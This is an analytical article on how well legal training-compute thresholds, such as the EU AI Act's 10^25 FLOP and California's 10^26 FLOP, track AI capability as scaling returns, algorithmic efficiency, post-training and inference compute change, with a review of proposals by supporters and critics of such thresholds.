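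All this suggests that reinforcement learning improved models with little compute in 2024 and 2025 because developers had previously done so little of it. There is much less public evidence about its returns at larger scales than there is for pretraining. If the returns remain good, developers will want large amounts of compute for it, but if they diminish quickly, reinforcement learning cannot replace pretraining as a source of progress for long.

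### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms are the other possible replacement. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from just under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 3-fold yearly gain, which means the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls to a third each year. Davidson mentions rumours of 10-fold yearly gains at AI companies.

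These differences greatly affect how long a capability requires large amounts of compute. The last column below shows how long it would take for one that first needed a 90-day gigawatt training run to need only as much compute as GPT-4's training used, a 170-fold reduction.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for required compute to fall tenfold | Time to fall from a gigawatt run to GPT-4's compute |
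|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 15 months |

The 1.9-fold annual rate comes from Patel and Han. They found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025, which multiply to about 44-fold over the six years. To separate the two, they combined recipes and datasets from different years, scored each resulting model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and calculated how much compute the older methods would have needed to match its score.

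In the experiment, the effects of the recipe and the dataset, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better dataset mostly helped regardless of which recipe the model used. But the result covers only public methods and excludes reinforcement learning.

Magic instead compared its own recipe with those of rival companies. It matched DeepSeek V4 Pro using about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. The gigawatt cluster described earlier could do that computation in about six minutes. Magic then scaled up tenfold, at a cost of about $4 million, and beat every publicly available open base model on its loss tests. It estimates that a model this good would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

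This impressive gap isn't an annual rate of progress, because two companies with different methods can be 50-fold apart in the same month. Magic could not include the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in its comparison because they are not openly available. Magic's recipe favours code and AI research over subjects such as local news and law. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 120-fold on computer science papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. None of these multipliers shows how well the model would perform after post-training.

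The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han measured the progress of public methods at a fixed small scale, while Magic measured one company's lead over others. Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold gains come from companies comparing each new model with what last year's methods would have needed. The lowest figure probably understates what leading companies achieve, since they don't publish their best methods. Magic's figure would exaggerate progress if someone treated it as the whole industry's gain in a year.

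### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

If most algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large runs, as mixture of experts did in the earlier example, developers would still need large amounts of compute even with better algorithms.

Magic found in its own work that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones. Patel and Han similarly think model research has mainly made very large runs possible. Their experiment never went above 10^19 FLOP, so it could not detect this benefit and may understate the value of better model recipes.

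Data may work in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger and somewhat poorer dataset. The 12-fold gain from data might therefore be smaller in a frontier run. Nobody has repeated the experiment at frontier scale to find out which of the two biases is larger.

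Davidson shows that a measured efficiency gain can depend on how much compute the new methods use. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. But if it ran the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might match the result with 2.5×10^25. The gain at constant compute is then 2.5-fold, and the rest of the reported gain came from using the new methods in a larger run.

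Davidson concludes that this bias is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, since their runs don't grow much in that time. It could be much larger in comparisons over many years. It would also matter if returns faded and companies stopped enlarging their runs, because the part of each gain that depends on growth would disappear. Algorithmic progress would then slow somewhat, just when those who argue against compute rules expect it to take over.

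Magic provides the best evidence that efficiency does not always require enormous runs. Its curve covers runs from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, and its advantage over other open models lasted through the tenfold scale-up. But a gigawatt run would use about 3,400 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and it is unknown whether the same recipe would keep its advantage at that size. Magic's early attempts to scale up also failed in many different ways before it had a stable method.

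### Research uses more compute than the final run

The cost of a final training run doesn't include the cost of learning how to do it. Companies also run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic data (text written by AI models for training other models), and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of companies' research and development (R&D) spending goes to the final training runs of released models.

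| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending before going public in January 2026. To estimate the share that went to final training runs, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted it into dollars using plausible prices and chip speeds. The resulting shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs to about 12%. Research also probably accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

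Even so, if OpenAI had cut the cost of its 2024 final runs to a tenth and changed nothing else, its total R&D compute spending would have fallen by less than 9%. In practice, more efficient methods would also make experiments cheaper, but a company can use that saving to run more of them. OpenAI's spending suggests that it does. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5, released that year, had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5.

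Anthropic describes its own situation similarly. Kaplan expects that a developer with no limits on the pace of its internal research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. But he also says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI R&D, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). 机器之心 reports that he has in mind its use for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. These statements are compatible because the first is about the size of a single run and the second is about the total compute a company needs. They may describe Anthropic better than its competitors, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家.

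A model with a low FLOP count may also depend on compute that its developer used for another model. A small model can be trained on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would get some of its ability from a run that probably used more. Epoch AI also notes that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training now take significant compute, whereas pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total when the EU was drafting its AI Act.

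### How much compute do new algorithms need?

Companies spend billions on research compute, but better algorithms may not require it. Barnett tried to measure the requirement directly. He identified 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, such as new architectures and faster ways to calculate the same result. For each one, he added up the FLOP for all the experiments in the original publication and recorded the speed of the hardware.

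Many of the innovations needed little compute. The original experiments for the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they changed how chips do a calculation without changing its result. Some of those nine still needed many chips for testing. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over a large cluster, used hardware about 600 times as fast as the eight chips used for the transformer.

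Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have ruled out only about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimate leaves out a lot, as Barnett acknowledges. Publications rarely report failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale may need far more compute than the original ones. The catalogue excludes post-training innovations and anything companies kept secret. It also gives every innovation the same weight, so a cap that allows half of the innovations might allow much more or much less than half of the gain. But researchers under a cap would probably economise, so the true requirement could be lower than the compute originally used.

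Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. That is a lot for a university, but a gigawatt cluster could perform that many operations in under 40 minutes.

The two sets of results are consistent if finding an idea takes little compute and showing that it works in a frontier model takes much more. A research group with a few chips can invent a method, but a company that wants to use it in a large run has to test it against many alternatives, at several sizes and alongside its other changes. Companies may also run so many experiments because they have the chips and each experiment is worth a little more than it costs. In that case, losing half their research compute would slow them by much less than half.

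This disagreement matters for proposals to limit compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, rather than the size of individual runs. Their definition works only if this would substantially slow progress. Barnett's figures on individual ideas give some reason to doubt that it would, while the spending figures suggest that leading companies find research compute very valuable. A direct test would compare how quickly similar research teams progress with different amounts of compute, but none of these sources reports one.

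Automating AI research could raise demand for compute again. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Automated researchers run on inference compute, so a company that relies on them needs chips for the researchers as well as for their experiments. If the automated researchers are good enough, human researchers with good ideas but few chips would become less competitive.

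Followers need less compute than leaders. They can read publications, train on a leading model's outputs, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. MiniMax's high share of spending on final training runs is consistent with this. Anthropic has also said MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

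### Four cases

Whether returns to compute hold and how fast algorithms improve are separate but connected questions. Loss depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If loss is so close to its floor that more compute no longer helps, a more efficient recipe won't help much either, except by making the run cheaper. Fast progress would then have to come from something that changes how loss scales with compute or improves capabilities another way, such as better reinforcement learning.

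The argument that algorithms will take over from pretraining is much stronger if pretraining fades for economic reasons than if the scaling law breaks. In an economic fade, ten times the compute may cost more than it is worth, but a tenfold efficiency gain costs almost nothing to use once someone has found it.

In the table below, slow algorithmic progress means roughly threefold a year or less, and fast means tenfold or more.

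| | Slow algorithmic progress | Fast algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns hold** | Compute for final pretraining runs | Compute for final runs and for research |
| **Returns fade** | Compute for reinforcement learning and inference | Compute for research, including AI researchers |

If returns hold and algorithms improve slowly, the largest pretraining runs produce the most capable models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Combined with threefold annual efficiency gains, this raises effective compute 15-fold a year, with physical compute accounting for about three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A developer without a very large cluster would fall behind and stay behind for years.

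If returns hold and algorithms improve tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year. Physical compute would still supply about two-fifths of that growth, so large runs would remain worthwhile for anyone who wanted to lead. The main change is that everyone else could soon match each capability with far less compute. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic illustrate this. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and new methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26 FLOP. He still expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

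Suppose instead that returns to pretraining fade and algorithms improve slowly. Developers would put their chips into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can raise capability without lowering pretraining loss. Compute would matter a great deal while those methods kept working, and much of it would go to running models rather than pretraining them. If returns to those methods faded too, compute would matter less, but frontier progress would also be slow. This is the only version of the four cases in which more compute would achieve little.

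Finally, returns to pretraining could fade while algorithms improve quickly. The final run would then use a small part of a developer's compute, and its size would indicate little about the model. Leading developers would still want large clusters to test ideas, produce training data and run AI systems that do research. Their lead would depend on keeping the results secret, because a competitor that obtained the training recipe could skip most of the experiments and need compute only for the final run.

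## How do legal compute thresholds perform under each outcome?

A fixed compute threshold gets worse over time whether returns hold or fade. If returns hold, it still covers the largest models, but it also covers a growing number that lag far behind them. If returns fade and better algorithms drive progress, models as capable as today's best will fall below it. Both problems are already visible. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers models well behind the frontier, while most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

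### What the laws count

The EU has the lower threshold and the broader powers. Article 51 of its AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such models as posing systemic risk, meaning that they could do serious harm across the EU market.

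The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also run tests that include deliberate attacks on the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

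Exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has the most advanced capabilities. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can accept or reject its argument. Under the part of Article 51 that Prighter reproduces, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data and the number of users.

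The EU AI Act counts more computation than most published estimates of training compute do. Those estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The Act's recitals also include other work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning fits that description too, but running the finished model to answer customers does not.

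A second, much lower threshold helps to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video, but call training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Providers of these models have lighter duties, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

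According to the Commission's FAQ, the Act covers models that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The Act could therefore apply to the unreleased models at the low end of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves.

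The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but seems to have left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged. The amending regulation, published on 24 July (European Union, 2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards were missing and progress in setting up national authorities was slow, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed the threshold as in force.

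In the United States, the thresholds are in state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model above the threshold and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 as enacted does not let a regulator designate a model below the threshold as covered. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold, also at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order on taking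 office.

### Two standards of danger

Whether a threshold has missed a dangerous model or caught a harmless one depends on how the regulator defines danger. A regulator that wants to see new capabilities as they arrive needs to catch each year's frontier models. One worried about a particular capability, such as help with building biological weapons, needs to catch every model that has it, including older models and those trained with little compute.

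A study by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), leaves this choice to policymakers. The Act's wording favours tracking the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

The two standards give quite different verdicts on a fixed threshold. Suppose that every developer has the same methods, that the largest training run uses F FLOP today and grows k-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years, the frontier model has an effective compute of F·(k·g)^t. The best model just below a threshold of T FLOP has T·g^t. The frontier model is therefore ahead by a factor of

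(F·(k·g)^t) / (T·g^t) = (F/T)·k^t

Efficiency gains raise the effective compute of the frontier model and the best uncovered model by the same factor, so the ratio between them depends only on how fast the largest runs grow. Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, used five times the compute of California's threshold. If the largest runs grew 4.6-fold a year, that ratio would exceed 100 after two years, and if they stopped growing, it would stay at five. In both cases, the effective compute of the best uncovered model grows g-fold each year. Efficiency gains therefore weaken the threshold every year by the other standard, but not by the frontier standard, as long as developers share the gains and keep their runs large.

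But developers don't share all their methods. If Anthropic's were ten times as efficient as a competitor's, a Claude model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP would match a competitor's model trained with 9×10^26, and California's threshold would cover only the competitor's. This can happen even if returns to compute hold perfectly. It may be happening now, because some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP reportedly advanced the frontier when they came out.

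### If returns hold

If returns hold, training compute remains a useful guide to which models are the most capable, at least among developers with similar methods. The problem is how many models will exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this number from trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and how compute is divided among models. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

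| Epoch AI scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027 | By early 2030 | Share outside the top 20 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 67% |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 91% |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 96% |

The last column applies a standard from Erben and colleagues, who think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the median scenario, the number of models above the threshold roughly doubles every year, and by 2030 more than nine in ten of them would be outside that group.

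These totals could overstate a regulator's workload, because they include older models that developers may have withdrawn. They could also understate it, because Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one pretraining run as a single model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one. A law that required a fresh assessment of every major version would create more work than these totals suggest.

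In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction but build nothing larger, for example because progress disappoints them. Only about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. This is fairly close to what one would expect if returns faded, yet the number of models above 10^26 still grows sixfold in three years. A large number of models above the threshold is therefore poor evidence that returns have held. The number can also grow because chips get cheaper while the threshold stays fixed.

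Anthropic's December statement gives some reason to expect the early 2027 count to be towards the low end, though other companies may rely more on large runs.

The numbers at the EU's threshold are larger and much less certain. Around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals spanned 25 to 2,007 models, and a regulator would struggle to plan its staffing from such a range. It is clear enough that the total will rise, though, because the gigawatt cluster described earlier would pass 10^25 FLOP about six hours into a run.

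When a threshold catches a harmless model, it creates work for both the provider and the Commission. The provider has to notify the Commission and either meet the full set of duties or argue that they shouldn't apply, and the Commission has to review the argument. Reviewing previous-generation models leaves its staff less time for new ones. Erben and colleagues also worry that research institutions and smaller developers would find the duties harder to afford.

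The extra models may not be harmless. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in early 2030 would achieve what took 2.7×10^27 FLOP in early 2027, which is almost as much compute as a 90-day gigawatt run uses. So a model far from the frontier in 2030 may be about as capable as the best model a gigawatt cluster could produce with early-2027 methods. If the earlier model deserved close testing, the later one is harmless only if society has adapted in the meantime, for example by fixing the software flaws that such models can find. Erben and colleagues expect some adaptation of this kind and count it as a reason to raise thresholds over time.

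### If efficiency gains dominate

The time a capability takes to drop below a threshold follows from the same quantities. If it first needed C FLOP and efficiency improves g-fold a year, it needs only T FLOP after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. Falling from California's threshold to the EU's is a tenfold drop, which takes about 2.1 years at threefold yearly gains and seven months at 60-fold. The table shows how long a capability that first needed a 90-day gigawatt run would take to reach each threshold.

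| Efficiency gain per year | From a gigawatt run to 10^26 FLOP | From a gigawatt run to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.5 years | 9.1 years |
| 3-fold | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 17 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a legislature has time to react. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover every model with the capabilities of a 2027 gigawatt run until about 2030, and a threshold of 10^25 would do so until about 2032. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, it would drop below both thresholds within a year and a half, which is less time than most laws take to pass. The actual times are probably somewhat longer, because some methods help mainly at large scale.

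Some models with strong results are already near or below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model is risky. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took roughly 8×10^24 FLOP, slightly under the threshold, though post-training or synthetic data could take the total over it. Magic's own model, which beat the open base models on loss, used about a tenth of the threshold. Low loss doesn't make a base model dangerous, but the EU's presumption is based on compute, and by that measure Magic's model looks ten times safer than one trained with an ordinary recipe at the threshold.

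The harm to the frontier standard depends on how developers respond. If they stop scaling up pretraining for economic reasons and keep their runs at 5×10^26 FLOP, the newest models remain above both thresholds. But if training efficiency triples each year, runs below California's threshold could match today's capabilities after about 18 months. If developers shrink their final runs instead, even frontier models could fall below that threshold. Jared Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

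Compute thresholds would work less well if the scaling law broke. If extra compute hardly lowered loss above 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP could be nearly as good as one trained with 10^27, so a threshold would no longer separate weaker models from stronger ones. Better algorithms would then mainly let more developers reach the same level of performance with small runs.

### Where post-training registers

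Legal thresholds can handle a shift from pretraining to post-training because both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning. A developer that used 6×10^25 FLOP for each stage would cross 10^26 even though neither stage did so alone. If reinforcement learning grows to dominate training, its compute will still count toward the thresholds.

Legal compute thresholds are poor at detecting improvements that take little compute. Erben and colleagues say it would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely" if developers reused existing pretrained models and greatly improved them with little extra computation. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, but OpenAI's series from GPT-4o to o3, whose loss stayed almost constant, now looks like at least a partial case. If the base model of such a series is above the threshold, so are its successors, but if it is well below, a small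 amount of post-training won't push them over, however much they improve.

The rules for other companies that modify a model leave a wider gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model itself becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. That equals a quarter of the base model's training compute, so another company doing the same work on the same base would have stayed below the limit. The limit serves its purpose of keeping thousands of harmless adaptations out of the system, but it is a poor guide to how much more capable the modified model is.

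Training on another model's outputs also weakens the link between compute and capability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, enough for a model trained at the EU's threshold to match one that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP. They point out that the Act doesn't make clear whether the first model's compute counts towards the second's when the first is below the threshold. Compute used to generate synthetic data does count, but the recital is unclear about whether the compute used to train the model that generated it counts too.

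Even without such questions, the totals are approximate. Erben and colleagues cite work finding that estimates based on chips and running time can differ by up to a factor of two from estimates based on parameters and tokens. A model declared at 7×10^25 FLOP could therefore be above or below California's threshold.

### Trading training for inference

Ansari's survey covers the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and an emerging British code of practice, and finds that none imposes duties based on inference compute. This omission affects coverage because a model can often make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, either to reason for longer or to produce many attempts and choose the best.

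Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the normal efficient level usually reduces the training compute needed by about two orders of magnitude. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that an increase of five to six orders of magnitude reduces it by three to four.

| Extra inference compute per answer | Saving in training compute | Training compute needed to match a 10^26-FLOP model |
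|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | About 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 to 1 million times (mathematics and coding) | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP |

Taken literally, the first row means that a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold compute can match one trained at California's threshold if it uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on each answer. In the second row, the smaller model might not even meet the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model.

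The cost of the trade limits how often it pays. Suppose a normal answer takes 10^15 FLOP, about right for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 5,000 tokens. Working 100 to 1,000 times harder adds 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per answer, while the smaller training run saves about 10^26. The saving is used up after 100 million to a billion answers. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would get there quickly, so its developer has good reason to train a larger model, which the threshold is more likely to catch. Someone who needs only a few thousand very good answers would never get there. Thresholds are therefore least reliable for rare, difficult tasks, and some of the most serious misuse would consist of exactly those. (The calculation ignores the fact that a smaller model usually needs less compute per token, which would make the trade more attractive.)

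The larger savings probably apply only where correct answers are easy to recognise. A program can test a million attempts at a piece of code and keep one that passes, but no similar check exists for business plans. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) model this process mathematically in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Their model reproduces the observed pattern that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The best strategy in their model also depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the AI model, which is a reason to doubt that one exchange rate could hold for all AI models.

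The 2025 rates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the rates come from experiments not designed to measure them. The rates also predate most of the training that teaches models to reason at length, which should make extra inference more valuable. Later work has mostly added theory and new examples rather than better rates. Ansari's 2026 illustration, a drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, has the same ratio as the first row of the table. The results for o1 and o3 can't provide a new rate either, because they combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers. Researchers could get a more useful measurement by taking models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, varying each model's inference budget, and finding where their scores match.

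The trade between training and inference compute matters less by the frontier standard, because users of the largest models can also pay for longer reasoning, so a larger model will often stay ahead at any given inference budget. It matters mainly to a regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability. For that purpose, a capability test also needs a stated inference budget, because a model may fail with a normal budget and pass with a thousand times as much.

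### The pressure to change the number

The Commission has to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller runs produce a given capability, but better hardware is a reason to raise it because large runs become cheaper and more common.

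Political pressure in the EU has mostly been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although it expected to start enforcement in August and tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

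Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because they judged in 2025 that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. That premise looks weaker at the end of 2026, at least for Anthropic. A threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the company's 2026 models, possibly including some that were the world's best when released. The Commission could still designate those models individually, using the criteria it had given lower priority.

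## What do supporters and critics of compute thresholds propose?

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds both accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk and that a fixed threshold goes out of date. They disagree about what should bring a model or company under regulation. Supporters would keep using training compute and revise the threshold. Critics would instead use a ranking of models or a company's spending, and some reformers would add rules on how developers run their models. If returns hold, the supporters' case gets stronger and one of the reform proposals loses its main premise, but the two best-known critics would have little reason to change their minds.

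The proposals are easier to compare using a hypothetical developer, Alder. It pretrains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP, then uses another 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning, producing one of the best models available. The pretraining alone falls short of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the total, 1.2×10^26, exceeds it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an "initial filter". They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller investigation. The filter lets regulators learn about powerful models early and makes companies spend money on finding out what those models can do. Precautions such as tighter security can also start at the threshold, but a company should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

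They propose that regulators add other measures "to the extent that scaling laws cease to hold" and compute becomes a worse proxy for risk. They suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used ones. But compute can become a worse proxy even while scaling laws hold. This happens in an economic fade, when developers move their compute elsewhere, and a regulator who waited for the scaling laws to fail would keep relying on a measure that had already got worse.

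In 2024 Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pretraining compute, which would leave Alder below California's threshold. They gave three reasons: scaling laws describe pretraining, post-training uses little compute, and developers fine-tune models so often that they would constantly have to re-measure the total. The second reason doesn't apply to a model like Grok 4, whose reinforcement learning reportedly used nearly as much compute as its pretraining.

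They also doubted that post-training could let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with far more compute. OpenAI's o3 has a weaker base model than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of that lead comes from o3's longer reasoning, so it is only a partial counterexample to their forecast.

Better algorithms are a reason both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it, because they let smaller runs reach a dangerous capability and also bring more small companies within reach of any given threshold. Cheaper chips have only the second effect. In Heim and Koessler's view, a threshold would need to fall no faster than algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, a threshold of 10^26 would need to fall to no lower than about 3.3×10^25, and it would need to fall by less if society had become better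 at coping with such models. They wanted US officials to review the threshold at least every couple of months.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, takes much the same view. The article describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and calls for a mechanism to update it. It adds that even where no threshold exists, a court deciding a negligence case could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

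The institute, also known as LawAI, wrote in its comments on a draft California report about frontier AI that "any threshold will inevitably become obsolete", so laws should make the number quick and easy to change. It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, but only "at present". This implies switching once some other measure tracks risk better and is about as easy to verify.

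The EU's record on updating its threshold is discouraging, since the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026. The power to update a threshold doesn't help much if political disagreement over whether to raise or lower it keeps anyone from using that power.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the standard example of a leading model, also argued for compute thresholds, on the grounds that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That argument is weaker now, because some of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025.

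### A ranking instead of a number

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She headed the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer, at the time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gives policymakers similar recommendations.

Part of the evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons exaggerate the point somewhat, because training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The models also come from different developers and years, and Heim and Koessler already accept that better methods reduce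 the compute needed.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast pretraining loss, while regulators need to know when dangerous capabilities will appear. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others have improved erratically. Regulators also need forecasts for years ahead, and small errors matter most over such long periods.

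Hooker thinks fixed thresholds suit stable quantities, such as the birth weight below which a baby gets extra care. For quantities that change, a better example to follow is the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and rises as incomes do. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures and compared with models of the same kind.

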